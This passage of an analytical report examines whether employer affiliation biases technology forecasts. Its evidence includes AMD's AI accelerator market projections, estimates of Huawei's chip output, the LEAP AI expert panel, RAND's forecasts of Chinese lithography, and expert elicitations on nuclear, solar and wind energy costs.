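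Huang's claim is harder to score because transistor costs are not public. A forecaster who took it to mean that computing would stop getting cheaper would have been badly wrong, since the price-performance of AI chips has kept rising quickly. Better designs and less precise arithmetic can raise price-performance even if each transistor costs as much as before.

Independent work can rely on opinions like these. *Apparate* (Das, 2024), a paper from a Barcelona university, notes that most computer architects think Moore's law is dead or nearly so and that Intel disagrees. It then adopts Intel's optimistic view to project transistor counts to 2050. Anyone who cites that projection as an academic estimate is relying partly on Intel.

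### AMD's forecasts of the AI chip market

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, regularly forecasts the "total addressable market" for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. This is the amount all customers will spend on accelerators from all suppliers. Like other chip sellers, AMD benefits from a high forecast, so the simple theory is that its forecasts will be too high.

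| Date of forecast | What it covers | Year forecast | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2023 | AI accelerators | 2027 | $150 billion |
| December 2023 | AI accelerators | 2027 | $400 billion |
| October 2024 | AI accelerators | 2028 | $500 billion |
| November 2025 | Data-centre computing, including ordinary processors | 2030 | $1 trillion |
| July 2026 | AI accelerators | 2030 | $1.4 trillion |
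| July 2026 | All AMD's markets, including PCs | 2030 | About $2 trillion |
| September 2026 | "AI chips", by one account | 2030 | $2 trillion to $3 trillion |

The first two rows show a true revision because they cover the same market and year. Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* (2023) reports that AMD also raised its figure for the current market from $30 billion to $45 billion. Later rows change the year, the market or both. The $1 trillion that AMD (2025) presented to financial analysts is therefore not comparable with the $500 billion before it. At the July 2026 event, according to Futurum's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Su said the $500 billion forecast for 2028 looked "conservative", but the replacement she gave was for 2030.

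The September figure may not be a revision. SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion*, an item in an investor news feed, attributes the figure to AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, and describes the market as AI chips. AMD's July slides already put the total market at $2 trillion, including $1.4 trillion for accelerators and $220 billion for server processors. Digital Citizen's *AMD Says It Now Holds 46% of Data Centre CPU Revenue* (2026) describes the same July total as covering processors, accelerators and complete AI systems. Comparing September's figure for "AI chips" with July's figure for accelerators would show a 43% increase in two months, which might reflect only a change of label.

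Sales give a better test. If growth is steady, AMD's original forecast of $150 billion in 2027 implies about $67 billion in 2025, and its December 2023 forecast implies about $134 billion. In the four quarters to October 2025, Nvidia alone reported about $144 billion of revenue from data-centre computing, excluding networking equipment. AMD estimates the whole 2025 market at about $200 billion. The first forecast was therefore far too low and the second was probably somewhat low, although some of the gap could come from counting complete systems where AMD once counted chips.

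This is awkward for any rule that marks down vendors' forecasts. If a forecaster had cut AMD's original figures by 30% to allow for its commercial interest, the implied market for 2025 would have fallen from $67 billion to $47 billion, which is further from the actual figure. AMD's interest may still have raised its forecast above what an impartial analyst with the same information would have said. If so, errors in that information lowered the forecast by more than the bias raised it, and correcting only the bias would have made the forecast less accurate.

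Later revisions are weaker evidence, because AMD has only replaced one forecast with another. At steady growth, the July 2026 figures imply an accelerator market of about $435 billion in 2027 and $640 billion in 2028. Both are above AMD's earlier forecasts for those years, but both years are still in the future. Hu was already treating the question as settled in an investor interview that Longport reproduced. She recalled that the $400 billion forecast had surprised people and called their surprise "unnecessary". Optimism about the market had grown by then, but sales for 2027 were still years away. The ITRS contributors also raised a forecast after a run of fast progress, and their new gate lengths were wrong.

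AMD's forecasts for the server processor market are rising even faster. It now expects that market to reach $220 billion in 2030 (Wang, 2026, *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*). Three months earlier it had expected just over $120 billion, and before that $60 billion. The first increase came from raising expected annual growth from 18% to more than 35%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $120 Billion Growth Driver Sitting Inside AMD's AI Juggernaut* (2026). Su cited "the demand signals we are seeing today" (quoted in Wccftech, 2026, *AMD Doubles Server CPU Forecast to $120 Billion*). Those signals may include duplicate orders that customers place during a shortage.

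A forecaster who uses all the available information shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If AMD's forecasts keep rising, either the news keeps surprising everyone or AMD is slow to adjust. If AMD is slow to adjust, its current figure is still too low. But all these revisions came from one investment boom, so they are close to a single observation. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that AMD will take business from Nvidia but describes AMD's $1.4 trillion market forecast as a best-case scenario.

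### Guidance to investors

AMD has been more cautious about its own sales. Fierce Sensors' *AMD bets on Data Center, AI growth after soft near-term forecast* (2024) reports that the company beat its forecast of $400 million in revenue from data-centre AI chips for the last quarter of 2023. In 2024 it sold over $5 billion of these chips, having first forecast $2 billion and then, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), more than $3.5 billion.

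A company that misses its guidance can expect its share price to fall within hours, so it has good reason to choose a number it will probably beat. It faces no such penalty for missing a market forecast made seven years ahead. AMD's guidance could have been low out of deliberate caution, and its market forecasts low because it underestimated the boom. These causes need different corrections because only the deliberate caution is likely to persist when the market slows.

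Guidance can be too high as well. Nvidia told investors to expect $8.1 billion of revenue for the quarter ending in July 2022, then reported $6.7 billion after demand for its gaming chips fell. SentiSense reports that AMD has told investors to expect about $70 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, roughly twice the 2026 level. This forecast is more useful for scoring AMD's judgement than the forecast of a $2 trillion market, because AMD will have to publish its actual revenue, while each outlet describes the $2 trillion market differently.

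### How many chips can Huawei make?

Policy interests are easiest to see in forecasts about a rival. Nvidia opposes US limits on its sales to China, so it gains when Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, looks strong. In May 2025 Huang told Bloomberg Television that Huawei's technology was probably comparable to Nvidia's H200. Two weeks later Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A low number suited Kessler's department because it was a sign that the controls were working.

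Huang's comparison looks generous to Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. The H100 is an older relative of the H200 and has lower memory bandwidth. The Council's article argues for keeping the export controls, but DeepSeek had no obvious reason to understate a Chinese supplier's performance. Huawei does compare better on whole systems than on single chips, because it compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

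Kessler's number looks low. People familiar with Huawei's plans put output of the 910C at about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), a Bloomberg report. That implies about 300,000 in 2025 from one model. An analyst at the bank Mizuho had forecast 700,000 for the whole Ascend range, TechNode reported, even though only about 30% of 910Cs came out usable. Some of the disagreement is about units, since each 910C combines two older chips and 300,000 of them can also be counted as 600,000. Huawei also had a stock of TSMC-made silicon, which a count of Chinese production would leave out.

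The US government's estimate of Huawei's output then changed along with its policy. When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, officials reportedly expected Huawei to make a few million 910Cs in 2026. That was about ten times the estimate from six months earlier, though Huawei's output had not grown that much in the meantime. A forecaster who treats government estimates as neutral should at least check what the government was deciding at the time.

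Epoch AI does not sell chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, its researchers Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so Nvidia's chips will provide about 25 times as much computing power in total. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. Epoch AI can start from reported revenue for Nvidia, but for Huawei it combines outside analysts' figures instead of measuring factory output independently. Any error those analysts share would therefore carry over into its estimate.

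Estimates also depend on which part of production the analyst examines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. According to Epoch AI's full report, the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which each chip needs, limits the number of finished chips. Both can be right, so someone who wants Huawei to look strong or weak can choose between the number of dies and the lower number of finished chips.

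Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, announced in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). The claim is plausible, since ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) had described Chinese suppliers overtaking Nvidia there by June. But outselling Nvidia reveals little about Huawei's capacity, because US rules had held back Nvidia, its main competitor. Official sales figures also omit smuggled chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

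Huang and Kessler both seem to have erred in the direction that suited them, like the students in the motorcycle case. But averaging their forecasts can't cancel the errors, because Huang was talking about quality and Kessler about quantity.

### Which statements erred in which direction

New processes and machines arrived later than scheduled, sometimes by more than a decade. The industry's targets were too ambitious for clock speed and, after 2001, for gate length, but each new generation arrived sooner than forecast. AMD's early market forecast was much too low, and its guidance during the boom was also low. Statements about Huawei tended to support the policy each speaker wanted. Only the schedules and the Huawei statements clearly show the bias you would expect from commercial or political interests, so this record is a poor basis for subtracting a fixed percentage from every forecast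 a chip company publishes.

Even these patterns rest on a handful of cases, chosen mostly because people still talk about them. Intel's delay, for example, is much better known than TSMC's punctual launches. The market forecasts come from one company during an extraordinary boom, and a similar review of telecoms equipment in 2001 would probably have shown that vendors were far too optimistic. Start-ups that promised a new kind of chip and went bankrupt are mostly forgotten, so the surviving companies' schedules make the industry as a whole look more reliable than it is.

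A fairer test would collect every dated prediction that a fixed list of companies made in, say, 2015, and sort them into the four kinds before looking up what happened. It would still cover only what companies chose to say in public, and their engineers may privately expect different dates.

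## Do industry experts answer forecasting surveys differently from others?

Surveys can reach employees whose private forecasts never appear in a press release. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks people inside and outside the AI industry the same questions. If commercial interest strongly affects what people expect from AI, the industry staff's forecasts should differ noticeably from everyone else's.

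*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that industry experts mostly did not answer its first three surveys differently from other experts. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Experts received about $167 per survey, with extra prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one.

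Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs, using the 14 questions on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Most questions asked about several dates or percentiles, so there were 68 forecasts to compare for each of the six pairs, or 408 comparisons. About 20 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, and 32 were. Murphy and colleagues call this similar to chance and conclude that the groups largely expect the same future.

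### How large a difference could LEAP have missed?

The 408 comparisons are not independent, because someone who expects heavy AI investment in 2027 usually expects it in 2030 too. If they were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of 4.4, and a result as high as 32 would come up by chance only about 1% of the time. If the five or so forecasts on each question always moved together, the standard deviation would be 9.7, and 32 would be unremarkable. The actual correlation is somewhere between these two extremes, so small differences between the groups may well exist.

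The total also includes comparisons that don't bear on commercial interest. Only half of the 408 involve industry staff, and the rest compare other groups, such as economists and computer scientists. If all 32 significant results came from the industry half, industry staff would differ significantly from other groups in 16% of their comparisons, about three times the rate expected by chance.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the small size of the groups makes these comparisons less powerful. In LEAP, experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of them gave central forecasts between 9% and 30%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 16 percentage points. With 76 people in each of two groups, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of seven points, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a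 gap of four. A test comparing the 20 employees of the five named companies with everyone outside industry would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about ten points, which is large given that the median forecast was only 18%.

LEAP's tests would probably still have detected a difference between industry experts and others if it were as large as the difference between experts and superforecasters. LEAP also surveyed 60 superforecasters, and comparing 60 people with 339 is only slightly more precise than comparing 76 with 76. Superforecasters differed significantly from the experts on about 30% of forecasts, usually because they expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%.

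If industry staff are slightly more optimistic about everything, hundreds of separate tests can each miss the difference. A better test would average each panellist's rank across the 14 questions and compare the averages of industry staff with those of other panellists.

### Who counts as industry?

LEAP sorts people by their main employer, which is a crude measure of what they stand to gain. An academic who owns Nvidia shares counts as an academic, and an industry employee with valuable stock options counts the same as one with none. It has no separate estimate for people who own shares.

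The industry group also combines opposing interests. Of the five named companies, only Nvidia mainly sells chips. The others buy them in large quantities, and some also design their own. If sellers overstate future demand and buyers understate it, as their incentives suggest, the group's median could look neutral even though most of its members are biased. This matters more for a question about chip prices than for one about AI companions, but none of the 14 questions was about chip prices, performance or output. The closest were about AI's electricity use and private investment in AI.

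Industry staff were also the hardest to recruit. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on the full sampling list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 8% to 11% of each of the other three groups. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. To adjust for this, Murphy and colleagues give more weight to the lab staff who answered, which barely changes the panel's medians. But weighting can't recover the opinions of people who didn't respond, perhaps because their employers don't let them discuss unreleased products. The comparisons between groups used unweighted data.

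Outsiders listen to companies, so even a perfect match between their forecasts and those of industry staff wouldn't show that companies' interests had no effect. Panellists who expected AI to use a lot of electricity often cited AI companies' announced spending plans. On whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, panellists with high forecasts most often cited a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one. If an optimistic claim raises everyone's forecast equally, it biases the whole panel without creating any difference between industry staff and outsiders.

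The panel as a whole can be wrong. In the fourth survey, from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Murphy and colleagues plan to score the groups as more questions resolve. Without those scores, LEAP's affiliation differences can't be used to estimate affiliation bias.

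### Why are company leaders so much more optimistic?

The experts on the panel, including those in industry, were far more cautious than the leaders of AI companies. Murphy and colleagues collected public predictions from four of these leaders. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he thought artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during President Trump's second term. Elon Musk agreed with a social media user who predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was the most cautious of the four, predicting artificial general intelligence in five to ten years.

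LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually pick each as the best match for reality. The average expert expected only 23% to pick the rapid scenario, which was the closest to the leaders' predictions. The median expert also expected white-collar employment in the US to grow by 2% by 2030, while Amodei had warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

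Commercial interest could explain the gap between leaders' and employees' forecasts. Company leaders make their forecasts in front of investors and customers, while an employee's answer in LEAP doesn't affect the share price and may win a prize if it is accurate. If this explanation is right, leaders and staff could hold similar views, and the gap would come from distorted reporting.

But the gap has other possible causes. The leaders see unreleased systems and internal plans, so they might have better information than most of the panel. People who expect AI to transform the world quickly are also more likely to found an AI company. And researchers looking for leaders' predictions tend to find the boldest ones, because journalists repeat those. Murphy and colleagues warn that the public statements don't correspond exactly to LEAP's questions.

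Researchers could give the chief executives the same survey, with the same accuracy prizes, and keep their answers private. If the executives gave roughly the same forecasts as in their interviews, we could mostly rule out exaggeration for an audience. Comparing their answers with those of their senior staff, who see many of the same systems, would then help show how much of the gap comes from inside information. The LEAP panel includes 20 employees of five companies, which is too few for this comparison.

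### Forecasts of data centres, chip prices and training budgets

LEAP's fourth survey included a hardware question, on the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity at the end of 2030. The median forecast was 92 gigawatts among experts, 86 among superforecasters and 83 among the public, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. These forecasts imply growth of 17%, 16% and 15% a year from the 2024 level of 36 gigawatts. The experts and superforecasters did not differ significantly, and all three medians fall inside the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

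That is a small spread for groups with such different knowledge. One likely reason is that LEAP gives all the panellists background information, including historical figures where they exist, so they start from similar data. Their agreement on this question is therefore weak evidence that the groups would agree if each relied on its own sources. The 92 gigawatts is also a median for all the experts, so it doesn't show what the industry staff among them expected.

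An earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), included more direct questions about hardware. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly specialists in threats to humanity's survival. Just over 30 of the superforecasters answered questions about the price of computation and the cost of the largest AI training run. The table compares their median answers with the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, as given in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and with estimates from Epoch AI.

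| Quantity | Superforecasters | Cotra | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations a dollar buys | 0.7 quintillion in 2024 | 3.8 quintillion in 2025 | About 4.2 quintillion by 2023 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 4.1 years (2024 to 2050) | 2.5 years (2025 to 2100) | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | About $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 |
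| Time for that cost to double | 8.4 years (2024 to 2050) | 2.5 years from 2025 | |

The superforecasters' hardware forecast soon proved too pessimistic. By 2023 a dollar bought about six times as much computation as they expected for the end of 2024, which was outside their 90% range. Their spending forecast did no better, since it implies that the largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025.

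Part of the difference in prices comes from the wording. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get, which she put at a factor of two to three. This difference in wording can't explain the whole price gap, or any of the difference in spending.

Some of the forecasters used outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that computation would cost more in future than it already did. Others argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting back. Anyone who bought chips for an AI lab in 2022 could have corrected the first group's mistake and would probably have doubted the second group's argument.

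The tournament's experts came closer to Cotra's inputs than the superforecasters did, by about a factor of ten. But only 14 to 21 experts answered these questions, and only five or six of them specialised in AI, so the results can't show how chip-company staff would have done. The tournament does show that a large group of proven forecasters with little obvious stake in chip sales can make a much bigger error about hardware than most people would expect a modest commercial bias to cause.

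### Will China build its own lithography machines?

The think tank RAND has compared experts with a forecasting crowd on a question about the lithography machines that US export controls aim to keep from China. Chip companies have strong interests in this question. Before the forecasting closed, a RAND researcher told the RAND Forecasting Initiative, RAND's public forecasting site, that her team would compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND analysts.

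*Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) asked about deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. To count, a Chinese machine had to be able to process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of a recent ASML model, before January 2026. The companion question, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), set a threshold of 90 wafers an hour before January 2030 for the newer extreme-ultraviolet machines. When forecasting closed at the end of November 2024, the site's crowd put the chance at 37% for the older type and 45% for the newer one.

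RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compares experts' forecasts with a crowd's. The experts took part in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of gathering a group's judgement. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the experts and the crowd named similar factors, but the experts were slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had.

By then only the first deadline had passed, so the experts' lead in accuracy is based on a single event. China seems to have missed that deadline. Tom's Hardware describes about five Chinese immersion machines, the relevant type, due at chip makers in 2026 for testing on production lines, with no published figure for their speed. A forecast of 37% for something that doesn't happen gets a squared error of 0.14, and one of 30% gets 0.09. A difference that small on one event isn't enough reason to choose one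 method over the other. The site also didn't score the crowd's answers, so participants had less reason to answer carefully.

The comparison also reveals little about commercial bias. If the experts were RAND's own analysts, as planned, they worked for an organization that sells no chips or chip-making machines. To learn whether affiliation affects forecasts, RAND would need to record each participant's employer, include some people from ASML and its customers, and report their forecasts separately.

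Public statements give a rough idea of what such a comparison might find. In 2024 ASML's chief executive suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which points to the mid or late 2030s. His company gains if investors believe it has no serious rival, but it might also want governments to think that export controls will only speed up Chinese development. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses history to reach similar dates. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography took 23 years from the start of commercial development in 1997 to TSMC's production of "5-nanometre" chips in 2020. If China's effort began between 2015 and 2021, the same interval gives 2038 to 2044. A second method, which matches China's current prototype to ASML's old ones, gives 2037 to 2039.

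The head of ASML, the company with the most at stake, was closer to the historical estimate than the crowd was. That estimate relies mostly on ASML's own experience, so it is not quite independent support for the forecast. China can also copy solutions that ASML had to discover, and it has hired former ASML engineers.

The crowd may also have been forecasting a milestone that was easier to meet. A machine capable of 90 wafers an hour would satisfy RAND's wording even if no factory made chips with it, whereas the AI Futures Project was forecasting large-scale commercial use. ASML had machines that could be described as "pre-commercial" from 2006 until 2019, so a small change in the definition can move the date by more than a decade. If an ASML engineer is asked when China will "have" the technology and defines the word differently from other forecasters, the interviewer could easily attribute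 the resulting gap to commercial interest.

### Would discounting industry optimism have helped?

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

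Suppose progress over some period turns out to be 100 on some scale, and company leaders had forecast 110, experts 80 and superforecasters 60. These numbers are invented, but they follow Todd's ranking. Cutting the leaders' forecast by 30% to allow for their interests gives 77, which increases the error from 10 points to 23. Averaging the leaders' and superforecasters' forecasts gives 85, which is also less accurate than the leaders' original forecast. Applying the same 30% cut to the experts because some of them work in industry would lower their forecast from 80 to 56.

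A small cut would have helped. If F is a forecast that is too high and T is the outcome, reducing F by a fraction d brings it closer to T only when

d < 2(F − T) / F

In this example, the limit for the leaders is 18%, and the ideal cut is 9%. If a forecast is already too low, any cut makes it worse. The forecaster therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the size of the bias, and knowing that an expert has a reason to exaggerate doesn't provide one.

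Forecasters also risk discounting twice. Some LEAP panellists explained their forecasts by citing leaders' past exaggerations, such as Musk's repeated promises about self-driving cars. Their answers already correct for hype, so a forecaster who marks down the panel's median for industry influence partly repeats that correction.

Todd's result doesn't show that company leaders are generally the best guide. After eighteen months of rapid progress, whoever was most optimistic at the start will look most accurate, and the same boom made AMD's early market forecasts look too low. Leaders also partly control the outcomes they predict, since they decide how much their companies spend. And underestimation wasn't universal. Epoch AI checked another survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 and found the median mostly close. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, respondents predicted 40% and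 the best result was 40.7%. Their one large error was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

Most of these scores are for forecasts of AI capabilities, where company leaders' advantage may come from having seen the next model. Hardware experts have a similar advantage when they know about unreleased chips, but it fades for dates beyond their company's current plans. Correcting for commercial interest might therefore improve their forecasts for 2035 even if it would make their forecasts for next year less accurate.

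## What does energy forecasting show about affiliation?

Few long-range forecasts by hardware experts are both on record and old enough to check, but more such forecasts exist for energy. Governments wanted to know how far research spending would cut the cost of clean power, so from about 2007 several groups in the United States and Europe asked experts for probabilities and ranges. The groups usually recorded where each expert worked, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. Many of these experts were in much the same position as a chip engineer, since their employers made, bought or competed over the equipment they were asked about.

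### Nuclear power and solar panels

*The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations* (Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) pooled three expert elicitations on the cost of nuclear power in 2030. After adjusting for differences in research budgets, reactor types and survey design, it found that industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher than academics did.

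The people closest to selling reactors were the most pessimistic about them, the opposite of what a simple theory of commercial interest predicts. Commercial interest could still explain this, because the questions were about costs at different levels of government research funding. A company that wants public support has some reason to describe its technology as expensive, and academics who want research grants have a reason to predict that research will make reactors cheap. But if commercial interest can explain a gap in either direction after the fact, it didn't predict much.

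In a later paper on solar power, Verdolini and her co-authors suggest a simpler explanation, which is that industry staff knew more about recent construction projects that had run late and over budget. This difference in information could explain the gap without any distortion. The historical record also supports the more pessimistic forecasts. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. If that pattern continues to 2030, the academics will have made the larger error.

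Location also mattered, with the American experts' median forecasts 22% below the Europeans'. If the two effects multiply, a forecaster who compared European industry staff with American academics would see a gap of about 69% and might attribute all of it to employers.

*The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues, 2015) pooled five elicitations covering 65 experts, 39 of whom entered the main analysis. An expert's type of employer made no statistically significant difference to the central, best-case or worst-case estimate of solar panel costs in 2030. With 39 people spread over three kinds of employer, the analysis could have missed a modest gap.

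Verdolini and colleagues think recent experience explains the contrast with nuclear power. Solar companies had recently seen prices fall quickly, while nuclear companies had seen budgets grow. This explanation fits both results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them. A better test would be to ask each expert about recent projects and check whether those who had worked on troubled ones were more pessimistic, regardless of employer.

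### Five technologies compared

*Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) extended the comparison to 16 elicitations and 169 experts, adding biofuels, bioelectricity (power from plant matter) and carbon capture at power stations. Much of its nuclear and solar data came from the exercises already described, so the study doesn't independently confirm the first two.

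They measured each expert's uncertainty as

relative range = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / 50th percentile

An expert who gives 7, 10 and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour as the three percentiles has a relative range of 0.8. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of industry experts on average, so a typical academic would have given a range of about 9 cents where the industry expert gave 8. Nearly all of this came from nuclear power, where academics' ranges were about 21% wider. For solar panels the difference was about 1%. (One sentence in the paper describes nuclear academics as less uncertain than industry experts, but its own regression shows the reverse.)

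The direction of the difference in best-case costs (the 10th percentile) also depended on the technology.

| Technology | Academics' best case, compared with industry's | Public-sector experts' best case, compared with industry's |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Cheaper | Cheaper |
| Carbon capture | Cheaper (weak evidence) | No clear difference |
| Biofuels | More expensive | More expensive |
| Bioelectricity | No clear difference | Cheaper |
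| Solar panels | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The carbon-capture row uses answers from only eight experts, so a few more could easily change it. The nuclear and biofuel rows are firmer. Industry experts look pessimistic about nuclear power but optimistic about biofuels, so someone who had studied only one of the two could have drawn the wrong conclusion about industry experts in general.

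### The effect of interviewing in person

How researchers collected the answers mattered more than who employed the experts. Nemet and colleagues found that experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post. The extra width came from lower best-case costs, with little change in the worst case. A good interviewer may get people to consider breakthroughs they would otherwise dismiss.

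In the solar study, experts interviewed in person gave central estimates around 60% lower than those surveyed online. If that held for an individual, someone who typed 10 cents into an online form would have told an interviewer 4 cents. Such a large effect deserves some suspicion. Nobody assigned experts to a method at random, and people who agree to a long interview may already be more open-minded. The in-person solar studies were also the ones published in peer-reviewed journals, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the interview from other differences between the research teams.

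Still, differences in how experts are surveyed could distort a comparison between chip-company staff and academics. If a forecaster visits the companies but emails a questionnaire to the universities, the company staff could look more optimistic and less certain even if both groups hold the same views.

### Wind forecasts that can be checked

The nuclear, solar and biofuel questions were mostly about 2030, so nobody can yet say which employers' experts were right. For *Forecasting Wind Energy Costs and Cost Drivers* (2016), Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 experts online in late 2015 about the levelised cost of wind power, the price per unit of electricity that would cover all of a project's costs over its life. The survey included a forecast for 2020, which allows an early check on wind forecasts.

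Forecasts differed most by employer for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. The median expert at a turbine or component maker expected costs to fall 9% between 2014 and 2030, compared with 36% at companies that develop, own, finance or build wind farms and 26% among researchers. For onshore wind, every group's median was between 22% and 26%.

Commercial interest could explain the offshore gap. A turbine maker that predicts much cheaper wind farms gives its customers a reason to ask for lower prices. A developer who wants governments to commission more offshore wind gains from predicting that costs will fall. The detailed answers partly support this, since the makers expected construction costs to fall 4% and the developers 18%. But the makers expected no change in financing costs, while the developers expected them to fall by a fifth. Turbine makers have no obvious reason to overstate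 financing costs, and developers may have known more about them because they arrange the loans.

Chance may also explain part of the gap. Only 12 equipment makers and 16 developers answered the question, and the survey allowed dozens of similar comparisons. The two groups' forecasts nearly converged for 2050, at 41% and 45%.

*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) later compared the forecasts with estimates of actual costs. The table shows these estimates beside each group's median forecast from 2015.

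| Employer | Onshore: forecast fall, 2014–2020 | Offshore: forecast fall, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Research organisations | 9% | 10% |
| Developers, owners and builders | 10% | 11% |
| Equipment makers | 12% | 4% |
| Other private companies | 10% | 12% |
| Others | 10% | 10% |
| **Actual fall, 2014–2019** | **28–36%** | **28–49%** |

Every group was much too pessimistic about how far wind costs would fall, and the error they shared was far larger than the differences between them. Even the most optimistic group for offshore wind underestimated the fall by at least 16 percentage points, while the medians of the most and least optimistic groups were eight points apart. Most experts hadn't allowed for a fall this large. The median expert saw only a one-in-ten chance that costs would fall by more than about 20%, for either onshore or offshore wind.

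When Wiser and colleagues scored the individual experts, they found no statistical relationship between type of employer and accuracy. People they had identified in advance as leading experts did better on offshore wind, and experts with broad knowledge did better on onshore wind than specialists in single components. The more accurate experts were also more optimistic, as you would expect after five years of falling costs. The sample included so few equipment makers that the test could have missed a real difference in accuracy, but it is one of the few that check whether accuracy varies by type of employer.

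The 2015 survey may have made the experts look more alike than they were. It included a suggested figure for current costs, which about 80% accepted. In some organisations, several people also agreed on a joint answer, which may have been closer to the company's position than to anyone's own opinion. In the 2020 survey, 140 experts had to supply their own cost figures. Differences between employers were still modest and mostly not statistically significant, so the suggested figure probably hadn't concealed a large difference. The organisers also promised not to attribute answers to individuals or their employers, so experts had little to gain by slanting their answers.

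### Why were so many experts too pessimistic?

Other energy technologies showed a similar pattern. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from experts and from simple models with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models extend past trends, either over time or as production accumulates. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and Meng told CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, that the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Two of the researchers, Verdolini and Diaz Anadon, had run expert elicitations themselves, so they had no obvious reason to favor the models.

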